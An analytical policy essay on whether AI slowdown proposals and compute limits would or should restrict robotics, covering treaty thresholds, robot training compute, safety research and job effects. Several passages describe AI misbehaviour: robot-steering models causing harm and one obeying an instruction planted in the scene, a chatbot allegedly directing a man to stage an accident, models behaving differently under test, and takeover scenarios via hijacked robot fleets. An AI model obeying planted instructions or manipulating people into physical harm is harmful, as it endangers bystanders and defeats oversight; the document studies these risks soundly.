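Newer robot models are often smaller. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) notes that most robot models start from general models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It presents a robot model built on Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model with 4 billion. If the robot model's developers used as many tokens as OpenVLA's did, the robot training took about 7e21 FLOP.

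### Comparing the result with the limits

OpenVLA's training run used about 1e22 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. The MIRI draft has the lowest ban, at 1e24 FLOP. Another proposal bans training above 1e25, and the remaining two regulate it from 1e25 and ban it above 1e27. Of the four, only the MIRI draft could affect a run like OpenVLA's.

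OpenVLA's training compute is very close to that draft's approval threshold for further training, 1e22 FLOP, and well below its cap of 1e23. The run exceeds the threshold if utilisation was more than about 41 percent. At 30 percent, it comes to 7e21 FLOP and needs no approval. At 50 percent, which Scher and colleagues assume, it comes to 1.2e22 and does need approval. A drafter who sets a threshold this close to ordinary practice should specify how developers must measure utilisation.

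The draft's rule on chips would cover OpenVLA's developers in any case. Their 64 A100s had the computing capacity of about 20 H100s, and the limit for an undeclared cluster is 16 H100s. The memory limit is stricter. If each A100 has 80 gigabytes, a firm could use only 16 of them outside a declared facility, and the same training would take eight weeks instead of two.

### Counting the general model underneath

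OpenVLA's developers started with Meta's pretrained Llama 2 language model and two pretrained vision models. Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation* counts all the compute used to train any parameters that affect a robot's actions, including this earlier training, and estimates OpenVLA's total at 1.1e23 FLOP. The robot training accounts for only about a tenth of this.

Proposals differ on which computation counts toward the limit when a developer further trains an existing general model. Scher and colleagues count only the further training if the original model predates the treaty. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) counts the computation used to train the original model, train it further and prepare the data. If a larger model produced synthetic data to train a smaller one to imitate it, a process called distillation, the larger model's training also counts.

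If a limit counts only the new training run, a firm could stay under it by turning a very capable open-weight model into a robot's planner with almost no computation of its own. Counting the original model's training as well would restrict even very small projects. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8e25 FLOP, so a university laboratory that fine-tuned it on a few hundred kitchen recordings would be over a 1e25 limit before it started.

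The European Union's rules offer a compromise. Their threshold of 1e25 FLOP applies to cumulative computation, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. But a firm that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it adds more than a third of the original computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. OpenVLA's developers added about a tenth of the original computation. A slowdown rule could use cumulative computation to decide which models are sensitive and added computation to decide who is responsible for them.

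The table shows how much the counting rule matters for OpenVLA and two of Nvidia's robot models. The figure for the OpenVLA run is the estimate above, and the other figures come from Epoch AI.

| What the rule counts | FLOP | Share of 1e25 | Position against the draft treaty's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, robot training only | about 1e22 | 0.1% | At the approval line |
| OpenVLA and the models underneath | 1.1e23 | 1.1% | Slightly above the 1e23 cap, if the cap were cumulative |
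| GR00T-N1.5, robot training only | about 1e23 | 1% | At the 1e23 cap |
| GR00T-N1.5 and the models underneath | 5.8e23 | 5.8% | Above 1e23 but below the 1e24 ban |
| GR00T-N1, the models underneath, and the largest Cosmos model, which may have generated some of its training data | about 3.1e24 | 31% | Above the 1e24 ban |

### The gap between robotics and the frontier

Epoch AI also estimated the cumulative training computation of 26 robot models that had handled real objects. It fitted one trend to the 14 that were among the largest of their time and another to leading general models. On 6 August 2025, the trend for robot models was at a hundredth of the level of the trend for general models. Training Figure's Helix took 8.8e22 FLOP and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took 6.1e22, while xAI's general model Grok 4 took 5e26.

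The comparison is more than a year old and leaves out some important models. Epoch AI excluded any model whose computation it could not estimate to within a factor of about 30, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. Google DeepMind, which developed some of the most capable robot models of 2026, may therefore be well above the trend.

Epoch AI's fitted values imply that cumulative computation for the leading robot models grew about 4.5-fold a year, nearly as fast as at the frontier. At that rate, the trend would have reached 1e25 FLOP around August 2026. But the robot models of mid-2025 were below the trend line, and the largest totals in the data belong to two systems from 2022, one of them SayCan, that used Google's PaLM language model as a planner. Those totals mostly reflect the size of PaLM, so the trend is weak evidence that robot developers themselves were about to reach 1e25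 FLOP.

### Data as the main bottleneck

Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train far larger general models. Google and Nvidia could have used a hundred times more computation for robots if they had expected it to help. Epoch AI therefore thinks robot models use less computation than general models because robotics is limited in how effectively it can use more. It identifies scarce data as a key constraint, based partly on correspondence with robotics experts.

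According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), developers train language models on trillions of tokens, 15 trillion in the case of one of Meta's Llama models, while the largest robot datasets contain about a million episodes. An episode is a recording of one complete attempt at a task. Using the same assumptions as for OpenVLA, a million episodes would contain about 12 billion tokens, roughly 1,250 times fewer than the Llama model's 15 trillion. This comparison understates the shortage of robot data, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical.

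OpenVLA's developers found that extra computation improved the model in one case but not in another. Language models usually go through their training data once or twice, but OpenVLA kept improving over many more passes, so its developers made 27. They also tried higher-resolution camera images, which tripled the training time but made no difference to performance.

Some developers disagree about whether computation, model design, energy or synthetic data holds robots back, and speakers at a 2026 industry panel could not settle the question (Humanoid Guide, *Compute Is Destiny*, 2026). The evidence that data is the limit is still more convincing, because it is based on how companies with plenty of chips use them.

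### Turning computation into data

Developers can partly make up for scarce recordings by generating data with computers. If a firm's own training runs are small, a chip limit would slow it most directly by restricting this data generation. Simulation already works well for walking and needs little computing power. The hobbyist controller mentioned earlier took about a minute on one graphics processor. Handling objects is harder to simulate. In the August 2026 essay *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, Michael points out that friction is difficult to simulate accurately, so developers usually add real recordings for tasks that involve delicate contact. According to the Stanford review, simulation is useful only when developers calibrate it against plenty of real data.

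Another approach uses a world model, which generates video of what might happen next in a scene. Nvidia's Cosmos world models supplied training data for GR00T-N1, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest of them took 3e24 FLOP to train. That is more than 20 times the cumulative training compute for GR00T-N1, a figure that excludes Cosmos.

Under the draft treaty, Nvidia could keep running its existing Cosmos models, subject to monitoring, but without an exception it could not train a new one as large, because 3e24 FLOP is above the treaty's limit. A robotics firm whose own training run was legal could still lose its supply of better synthetic data. To spare robotics, the treaty would have to exempt world models as well as robot models. That exemption would be risky because a model that predicts how the world responds to actions could be useful for much more than robots.

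### Dearer chips

The formulas count only the final training run, but a developer also pays for the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of research computing at three AI companies. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, OpenVLA's final run would cost about $43,000. If final runs take a similar share at robotics firms, computing for the whole project would cost between $190,000 and $450,000, and doubling chip prices would double that cost. A well-funded company could absorb the increase, but a university laboratory might have to drop the project.

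Whether a slowdown raises chip prices depends on its design. A cap on chip production would probably raise them. The MIRI draft allows such a cap, and Plan A includes one as a limit on total computing power. A ban on large training runs could lower prices, because the biggest buyers would have less reason to buy chips, unless they used them to serve more customers. SB 27 might also free some chips, since it limits only the share of computing that the largest developers use for research. A rule that stops frontier companies could therefore make training cheaper for robotics firms.

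The body maker is more exposed to prices than to any training limit, because each humanoid it sells contains at least one processor.

### Losing new general models and keeping old ones

A pause on frontier training would also deprive robot developers of better general models. Michael argues that this matters little for most current robot models, because the small open-weight models they use to interpret instructions and recognise objects are already good enough, so a new frontier release rarely makes a robot more skilful. Physical Intelligence's π0 used an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion.

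Those small models would remain available. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and their treaty restricts only large modifications, so the robotics firm could keep collecting demonstrations and retraining from the same starting point for years. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, report that Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of a set of difficult manual tasks. Training on so little data takes far less computation than a run like OpenVLA's. However, the robots succeeded only about half the time, so this way of adding a skill is not yet reliable.

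Firms that use a frontier model as the planner would lose more. Rivière and Denain expected general models to play a growing part in deciding what a robot should do, and by late 2026 Astra was directing a humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. Michael also describes ways a future model could suddenly advance robotics, such as building much more realistic simulations or working out a robot's movements from ordinary video. Michael is unsure any of this will happen, because robots may need more real recordings. But if it did, it would get around the shortage of robot data, and a pause on frontier models would delay robotics far more than the size of robot training runs suggests.

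### A dispute over manual labour during a pause

Two commenters on an online forum disagreed about how far robots would spread under an AI pause. One predicted that robots would replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027. This commenter thought that current models were intelligent enough and that the remaining problems were fairly ordinary engineering: choosing which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs and perhaps making processors more energy-efficient.

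The other commenter was confident that robots would not reach 10 percent by 2030 with or without a pause, at least if that meant completely replacing people in a tenth of the physical tasks done by hand in the United States at the start of 2026. The commenter also objected that "pause" was ambiguous. If a pause limited the supply of AI chips, as the commenter said most advocates wanted, training robots would become more expensive too. Robotics would slow less than language models because data is its main bottleneck, but the difference would be smaller than it looks, since generating simulated data also takes a lot of computation.

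The reply is right about the mechanism but overstates how common chip limits are. Most of the proposals discussed earlier restrict training runs, research or the pace of development. Only the MIRI draft and Plan A would clearly restrict the supply of chips. Under the others, robot developers could probably buy as many chips as before.

Evidence from early 2026 favours the sceptic on the forecast. Rivière and Denain found that most jobs involving handling or assembly were still confined to the laboratory, that robots typically worked three to ten times more slowly than people, and that developers rarely showed a skill carrying over to new objects or places. Robots have improved since then, but factories would also have to build an enormous number of machines in about three years for robots to do 10 percent of manual labour. The optimist's reasoning also suggests that a pause would have some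 effect. The commenter advised robot makers to wait a year or two before settling on designs, because the models of 2028 would probably learn particular jobs faster. A pause from 2027 might prevent those models from being developed.

### What would change the answer

The conclusion that a 1e25 FLOP limit mostly misses robot developers holds only while their training runs are small, and those runs may grow. Epoch AI estimated the largest robot-specific training effort at about 1e23 FLOP in mid-2025. If such efforts grew 4.5-fold a year, the rate of the cumulative trend, they would reach 1e24 FLOP around the end of 2026 and 1e25 in mid-2028.

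Large fleets of working robots could supply the data for that growth. Using 1e25 FLOP to train a robot model with 100 billion parameters, about twice the size of the largest RT-2, would take about 17 trillion tokens, or 1.5 million hours of recordings at ten images a second. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record that much in 11 weeks. A shortage of recordings would then no longer prevent a company from training such a model, but it might choose not to, because much of the data would be repetitive and a model of that size would be hard to run inside a robot.

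Regulators could also lower the threshold. If the MIRI draft's approval threshold were cut to a third, about 3e21 FLOP, OpenVLA's training run would exceed it at any plausible utilisation. If general models replace robot models, many robotics firms will have no training run of their own to measure.

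## Judging the safety arguments for including robots

Compute limits miss most robot developers, so drafters who want to cover robots must include them explicitly and justify doing so. Some writers on AI safety argue that robots could turn a hack or a software failure into physical harm, accumulate while model development is paused, and end AI's dependence on human workers. Research on robot safety also lags far behind investment. Other safety writers reply that the danger comes from how well an AI system thinks, whether or not it has a body. These arguments differ in strength and support different kinds of rules.

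### Hacked and malfunctioning robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, argues that capable robots could become a serious weakness in national security, and that governments should shape their design before people come to depend on them. Robots are computers that can move, so attackers can hack them, and millions already share roads, homes and workplaces with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, might exploit a flaw common to many robots, take them over at the same time and direct each one intelligently.

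They set aside robots that a hostile state builds for its own army and consider machines already at work inside the United States. Their table of threats, paraphrased here, sorts the possible harms by attacker and severity:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalks or threatens leaders, staff and their families | Sustained campaign | Insurgency by people, AI and robots together | General warfare by the same combination |
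| Organised group | Stalks or threatens its opponents | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individual | Stalks or extorts people and their families | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

In the most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones attack the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping.

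The paper's main concern is robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model. The computing condition now looks too narrow, because a robot with modest processors can use a planner as large as Astra over a good connection. Onboard computing matters more to whether a robot can be stopped, because a company can switch off a planner in its own data centre but not one that runs inside someone else's robot.

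#### Nine restrictions and their cost

Vermeer and colleagues recommend safe design first, then security, then law. They also list nine narrower restrictions as examples. Two of these would keep AGI away from the software that controls mobile robots. The robots would run on specialised software, and AGI could not write or download a controller without a person's direct approval.

Three more proposed requirements cover robots' connections. Robots would accept wireless signals only from authorised sources and receive updates only while parked and plugged in at an approved charging station. They would also keep an encrypted channel through which an authorised person could take control.

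Another three restrictions deal with robots that stray or fail. A robot would have to obey keep-away signals from places such as refineries and broadcast its location and status. If it malfunctioned, it would have to shut down in a way that protects people first and infrastructure second. The last restriction would limit speed, range of motion and force where the job allows, so that a care robot couldn't pinch the person it lifts.

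Some of these rules work against each other. Every receiver that a robot must carry gives an attacker another way in. A robot that updates only when plugged in cannot be patched for a newly discovered flaw until it returns to its charger.

Strength, reach and intelligence make a robot useful both to its owner and to a hijacker. Vermeer and colleagues think that restricting the spread of highly capable mobile robots would reduce the risk most, but they find few if any broad restrictions that a government could adopt without regretting the economic effects. Bans also need wide agreement, inspectors would struggle with so many machines, and a designer can obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues would therefore usually decide whether to allow a robot based on where it would be used. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, could be allowed in an ordinary office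 but not in a military command centre. Their clearest candidate for a complete civilian ban is a generally capable, AGI-enabled robot with weapons.

RAND published the paper as an expert perspective. It contains scenarios and reasoning but does not measure how often AI-driven robots cause harm or how easily someone could hijack a fleet.

#### What experiments have measured

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often general models cause harm when they steer robot arms. It tested them on hazardous tasks, 92 in simulation and 13 on a real arm. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as putting a phone in water. In others, the danger was in the scene, such as a laptop in the path of a full cup or a note with harmful instructions. A run counted as harmful if it caused damage or risked it, as when the arm carried a knife over someone's hand. Harm rates ranged from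 9 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77 percent for Grok 4.7 on the real arm.

The researchers then added a safety layer, in which a small, fast model uses the camera images to score the safety of the whole task, of each proposed action, and of steps that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper. The harm rate for GPT-6 Astra fell from 11 percent to zero over 276 simulated runs. For Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the layer made runs less than 2 percent longer on average. On the real arm, four models caused no harm in 13 runs each. This is a small sample, since a robot that caused harm in one run out of five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of completing 13 runs without harm. Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 38 percent of its runs, partly because it moved the arm unsteadily.

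These results support the claim that errors in a model become physical accidents, but they provide much less evidence about mass hijacking. Apart from the two weakest models, only GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction planted in the scene. It picked up a knife instead of the ketchup because of a message on a tablet. Nobody tried to break into the robot's own software, and an attacker who managed that could presumably switch off the safety layer.

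#### Whether ordinary security is enough

Vermeer and colleagues concede that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if manufacturers applied them properly. Many of the machines in their scenarios are cars and drones, which can crash into a target without general intelligence. A pause on frontier models would not fix the flaws in these machines.

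They answer that AGI changes the scale of attacks. Police can deal with a criminal who hijacks one delivery van, but few security teams have prepared for an attacker that can take over a hundred thousand machines and give each one sensible orders. This argument is plausible but still speculative. It justifies much stronger security and, in sensitive places, less capable robots, but it gives little reason to slow robotics as a whole.

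### Bodies that accumulate during a pause

A slowdown that covers only models lets manufacturers keep building robots. Owners can replace a robot's software overnight, and some general models can now control robots they have never been trained on. Once a pause ended or somebody broke it, a far more capable model could be controlling millions of robots within days. Critics of pauses make a similar point about chips, which would also keep accumulating during a pause.

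The premises come from published work, but applying them to a pause is an inference. Vermeer and colleagues describe millions of robots that a software update could make serve an attacker. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the model-testing organisation METR says that once AI is good enough to operate existing robots, it may already have many of them to use.

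The number of humanoids added during a pause would depend on its length. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and were doubling output every six months. They distrust that rate because it starts from such a small base. In one of their scenarios, output reaches about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and doubles every nine months. If a pause began then and growth continued at that rate, a six-month pause would add about 130,000 humanoids and a three-year pause about 3.2 million. Even if each robot lasted only two years, nine-tenths of the 3.2 million would still be working at the end of the pause, because most would be fairly new.

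The supply of parts could limit production. Humanoid joints need high-precision reducers, gear units that trade a motor's speed for strength, and the world currently makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to be able to make enough for 1.5 to 3 million a year by 2030, so the three-year figure is near the top of what they consider likely without a surge in demand.

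#### Why buyers might not buy

Businesses rarely buy large numbers of machines before the software for them exists, so if a pause kept robots clumsy, sales might stall and few robots would accumulate. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts 2025 production somewhat higher, at more than 20,000 humanoid robots, but finds only about 10 percent of them in real-world use. Most of the others went to research, data collection and entertainment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the gap between impressive demonstrations and millions of affordable, independent robots "enormous".

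However, a pause on frontier training would not stop robot software from improving. As robotics firms retrained their small models, robots would become useful for more jobs and sales would grow. A warehouse may buy a humanoid to carry boxes, but better software could use its hands and legs for other tasks. The argument therefore depends on how much more today's robots could do without new hardware.

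Cotra thinks poor "brains" hold humanoids back more than poor bodies do. Lee points to the hardware, noting that robot hands lack a human's sense of touch, batteries run down, and motors wear out. Better software won't make a robot useful if its elbow fails and it has to return to the factory every week.

Recent tests give Cotra some support. Zhu and colleagues cite an Nvidia report in which Astra succeeded at simulated tasks much more often than π0.5, a specialised robot model, though each call to Astra took about 285 times as long. Denain and Rivière note that Physical Intelligence has done high-precision work with simple grippers. But Astra did badly in another test that involved fitting puzzle pieces precisely. Today's robot bodies could probably do more than they do now, but still much less than a human worker can.

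Humanoids are also a small share of all robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners, which even a very capable model could do little with. A model could do more with drones, which a cap on humanoids alone would not cover.

### Independence from human workers

AI systems depend on people to run power stations, mine raw materials and repair the machines in chip factories. An AI system that turned on humanity would cut off its own supplies, which gives people some protection and leverage. Robots that could do all of this work, including building more robots, would take both away. On this argument, a slowdown should limit robots to preserve that dependence.

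Cotra calls the end point self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems and machinery that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. In January 2026 she thought this possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. His caution comes partly from the history of delivery robots. After visiting a university where Starship's wheeled robots were delivering lunches, he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later they weren't, although the technology had worked from the start.

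#### How fast robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, ask what would happen once robots could build one another. They work at the research organisation Forethought and call their paper a rough research note. They expect three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives them constant advice. Better work, better-run firms and an influx of former office staff might raise physical output about tenfold.
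- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the workers, and networks of factories reproduce themselves without people.
- **Nanotechnology.** Machines on a minute scale build things faster than large ones can.

Davidson and Hadshar use data on American manufacturing to estimate how fast the robots would multiply at first. In 2022, manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of plant and equipment they used. If all that value took the form of new plant and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think highly capable AI management could reduce this to a year or less.

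They also work out how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. They assume it costs $100,000, works day and night, and is twice as productive as an average labourer on $40,000 a year. It would do six labourers' work, worth $240,000 a year, and earn back its price in five months. The authors lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories are slow and expensive to build. They then halve the result because AI would replace costly human planning.

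Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, until the stock doubles in weeks or even days.

These figures are uncertain. The manufacturing calculation leaves out mines and power stations, which generally need more equipment for each dollar of value they add, so including them would slow the growth. The humanoid calculation assumes a robot that can do every physical task as well as a person, and no company has one. The paper also gives the initial doubling time as about a year in one passage and a few years in another. But even slow self-replication would matter, because if the number of robots doubled every three years, it would grow tenfold in a decade, and the new factories could supply chips and electricity for more AI. That would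 make it harder to maintain a slowdown that relied on scarce computing.

#### Control without robots

One objection to limiting robots is that it would not prevent AI-directed human labour, which comes first in Davidson and Hadshar's sequence and needs only better AI thinking. An interview summary, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, describes unskilled workers doing construction jobs while superintelligent AI coaches them by phone. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take control of the world while people still did essential physical work for them. She also thinks very capable AI might skip robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

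Defenders of robot limits can reply that it matters how many people the AI would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions now keep AI running, and an AI system would find it very hard to coerce or win over that many. If robots reduced the number to a few thousand, a small group of collaborators might be enough. Lee doubts that it could fall so low. He says a machine can do 99 percent of the work in many jobs, but somebody still has to be at the mine in Chile to do the rest. Still, robots could weaken human leverage long before they replaced everyone, so limiting them could be useful before AI became self-sufficient.

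Dependence on people restrains human rulers too. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for robot safety, point out that a coup needs thousands of people to go along with it, but with an automated army it might need only a few at the top. They also warn that automation is hard to undo, because once machines do most of the work in a sector, its buildings suit machines and people forget how to do the job.

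### The gap between investment and safety research

Companies are spending heavily to make robots more capable. If hardly anyone is working to make them safe, a slowdown could give safety research time to catch up. In the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking count $18.7 billion raised by mid-2026, $7.9 billion of it by companies that mainly develop robot models and related software and $10.8 billion by companies that mainly build humanoids. They write that dedicated funding for the safety of general robot models, "to our knowledge, rounds to zero".

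They reached the total by adding up what each company had raised. Their post names six companies, including Skild AI and Figure AI, and groups the rest as "others", with the full list in a separate paper. The total includes all of the $1.23 billion raised by World Labs, although robotics is only one of several uses for that company's models. Without World Labs, it would be about $17.5 billion. The total also excludes what Google and Nvidia spend on robotics from their own revenue, so overall spending is probably much higher.

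The zero is harder to interpret because it covers only dedicated funding, which leaves out safety work that companies pay for from general budgets. For example, Google DeepMind has produced ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests for physical safety. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) rates it as the most rigorous evaluation of its kind among the work it reviews. Häon's (2026) call for papers for a November workshop on robot safety lists a speaker who leads such work in industry. Häon and Stocking also have an interest in the matter, since they founded an institute that seeks donations for this research. The gap is surely large, but nobody has measured it properly.

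#### Whether chatbot safety carries over

Häon and Stocking doubt that safety methods for chatbots work as well on robots, and the lack of dedicated funding matters more if they are right. They cite an experiment in which Claude, while steering a robot, agreed to photograph confidential material and pass it to the user, although it would refuse to reveal such material in text. Many robot models also contain separate parts that generate movements, and researchers know little about how to inspect or correct these parts.

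The post appeared before Astra's release in September, and its statement that nobody used language models to control robots directly is out of date. Methods used for chatbots may work better on robots controlled this way. Zhu and colleagues reduced harm partly by giving the planner written safety rules, much as a company instructs a chatbot. Robots that run on specialised models remain a separate problem.

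#### What extra time would achieve

A slowdown could make safety research harder, and it wouldn't in itself add researchers. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, few academic groups have the robots, simulators and computing they need. Alt and colleagues want to experiment on real machines because a model may detect that a simulation is a test and behave differently. A rule that made robots scarce or expensive would slow this research too.

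Buyers also put some pressure on companies to make robots reliable. Few households would keep a robot that fails one time in five, and Häon and Stocking agree that companies will have to fix such failures to sell their robots. But they worry about robots that do well in every evaluation and then cause harm in circumstances nobody thought to test. Customers can't detect that weakness when they buy a robot, so the market won't correct it. Extra time would help if a rule required developers to use it to look for such failures.

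### The view that the danger lies in cognition

Many supporters of a slowdown think that robot bodies add little to the danger from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction, argue this on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* They say an AI system on the internet can do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer. If it needed robots, it could hack them or trick people into handing them over, and companies might put it in charge of fleets of them anyway.

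Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares AI systems without bodies to an imagined vast and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. It argues that we should worry about such systems for the same reason we would worry about those people. On this view, a treaty that stops dangerous models doesn't also need to limit robots, and limiting robots wouldn't make up for failing to stop those models.

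The evidence so far supports part of this argument. Häon and Stocking acknowledge that it would currently be easier for frontier AI to get people to act for it than to do the same things with a robot. They also describe a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami airport to stage an accident and destroy a truck. The truck didn't come, and he went home. Häon and Stocking take the case as a sign that human involvement can prevent harm and that a robot would remove this safeguard. The case is weak evidence for that, because a robot couldn't have destroyed the missing truck either. If the allegation is true, the case does show that a chatbot can get someone to act.

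Lee has written in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots are agile enough to repair overhead power lines or underground cables. An AI system would therefore need people to maintain its electricity supply. One reader replied that humans are not a safe "air gap", since conspiracy theories have often persuaded crowds to act on false claims. According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves several questions unsettled, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

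How much robots add to the danger probably depends on how well the AI can manipulate people. A system that could outwit almost anyone could get people to do physical work for it, so robots would mostly save it time. A less persuasive system, or a criminal using one, would run into people who refuse, make mistakes or call the police. Robots would remove those obstacles. Limits on robots therefore offer the most protection against AI that can operate a machine well but can't reliably manipulate people. The objection from cognition is strong against the claim that robots are the main danger, but much weaker against the claim that they add to an existing one.

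#### Whether robots are easier to stop

Sceptics can add that robots are slow and conspicuous. Software can copy itself across the world in minutes, while a humanoid has to be built in a factory, needs frequent charging and can't easily hide. Someone standing next to it may also be able to switch it off.

A single slow robot is easy to shut down, but a large fleet is harder. Alt and colleagues note that people might have to go to warehouses, hospitals and private homes to do it. A permanent network connection would make shutdown quicker, but it would also give attackers a way in and create privacy problems. Fleets that depend on a planner in a data centre are easier to stop because the company can turn the planner off, though a robot with its own movement model might carry on with its current task. Some robots, such as drones and cars, also move fast.

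### Which rules the arguments support

The table matches each argument to the rule it best supports and the imaginary developers that rule would affect most. The sources don't make these connections, except in RAND's recommendations on security.

| Argument | Best-supported rule | Developers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Robots turn hacks and errors into physical harm | Security and safety standards | Body maker, and whoever supplies its software |
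| Bodies accumulate during a pause | Control over software updates; in a long pause, limits on manufacture | Body maker |
| Robots end dependence on human workers | Limits on robots in robot factories, chip factories and power supply | Body maker, robotics firm |
| Safety research lags investment | Slower release of robot models, subject to tests | Robotics firm, frontier company |

Governments could adopt security standards without slowing development. The risk of hacks and errors does not by itself justify going beyond such standards, except for armed robots and robots in sensitive places.

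Only the gap in safety research directly supports slowing robot models. Limiting training computation would be a poor way to do this, because robot training runs are small. It would fit the argument better to require developers to pass agreed safety tests before selling more capable robot models. Those tests would have to measure usefulness as well as harm. Zhu and colleagues tested a commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, that would get a perfect score on a test that counted only accidents. It caused no harm, but it safely completed only 28 percent of its runs. It would not put down a plate after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy.

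Two of the arguments support limits on manufacturing robots, but they apply to different machines. The argument about accumulation applies to any capable robot, including a household humanoid. The argument about dependence on human workers applies mainly to industrial robots in a few supply chains, since a robot that folds laundry does little to keep a chip factory running. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could ban fully autonomous production of hazardous materials from start to finish. A similar ban on fully autonomous robot and chip factories would preserve human leverage and be much less burdensome than a cap on all robots.

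Neither argument requires a general cap now. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new humanoid factory takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although an existing car plant can be converted in six to ten months. Governments would therefore have some warning of a surge, and a law could set the output level that triggers a cap. That level would have to be low, because humanoid production was recently doubling every six months.

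For a short pause, controlling updates would be less burdensome. The agreement could keep new models out of existing robots for some months after training resumed, while developers tested those models in a small number of machines. This would restrain a careless company, but it would be much less useful against an AI system that could break into the robots by itself, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

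## Weighing jobs, lost benefits and existing safety law

Many people who support a slowdown are worried about their jobs. A rule meant to protect jobs would need a different scope from one meant to prevent loss of control, and it would concern robots much more.

The risk of losing control of AI depends mainly on how capable the best models are, while job losses depend on how many machines employers install and how quickly. A frontier model that its developer never sells puts nobody out of work, but a rule against loss of control should cover it. A warehouse robot with a small model could replace as many pickers as one controlled by a frontier model, so a compute threshold would do little to protect the pickers' jobs. A more useful trigger would be the number of robots installed each year at a site or in a trade. The rule would then apply to the employer that buys the robots, which is not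 one of the four developers considered so far.

A pause meant to keep AI under control can end once developers show that their models are safe, but a safe robot can still take a worker's job. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of the risks from robots and the laws that deal with them, notes that economic harm may come from machines that work too well. A pause meant to protect workers would have to last until they had other jobs or another income.

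Limiting robots to protect jobs might not need a treaty. Care homes, building sites and most warehouses serve people nearby, so a national rule could protect work there. If a country limits robots in its factories, however, foreign factories may undercut them and the jobs may disappear anyway.

### A bill that cites robots and limits data centres

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026, gives robots as one of its reasons. Its findings quote Elon Musk's prediction that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and mention a reported Amazon plan to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. (The New York Times, which reported the plan in October 2025, described these as people Amazon could avoid hiring by 2033, not workers it would dismiss.)

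The ban covers only the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. Companies could still build and buy robots, and train the robots' models in existing data centres. Amazon could carry out its whole plan during the moratorium if it had enough computing capacity. The ban would slow robotics only by making computing scarcer, which would affect robots that rely on a remote planner more than those that rely on onboard processors.

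The conditions for lifting the moratorium could affect robots more than the moratorium itself. Before it could be lifted, Congress would have to pass laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release and ensuring that workers benefit from the gains of "artificial intelligence and robotics". A robot that runs on AI would presumably need that approval, and officials would consider "the health and well-being of working families" as well as safety. The laws would also have to include policies to "prevent" job displacement, a much stricter requirement than compensating people for it.

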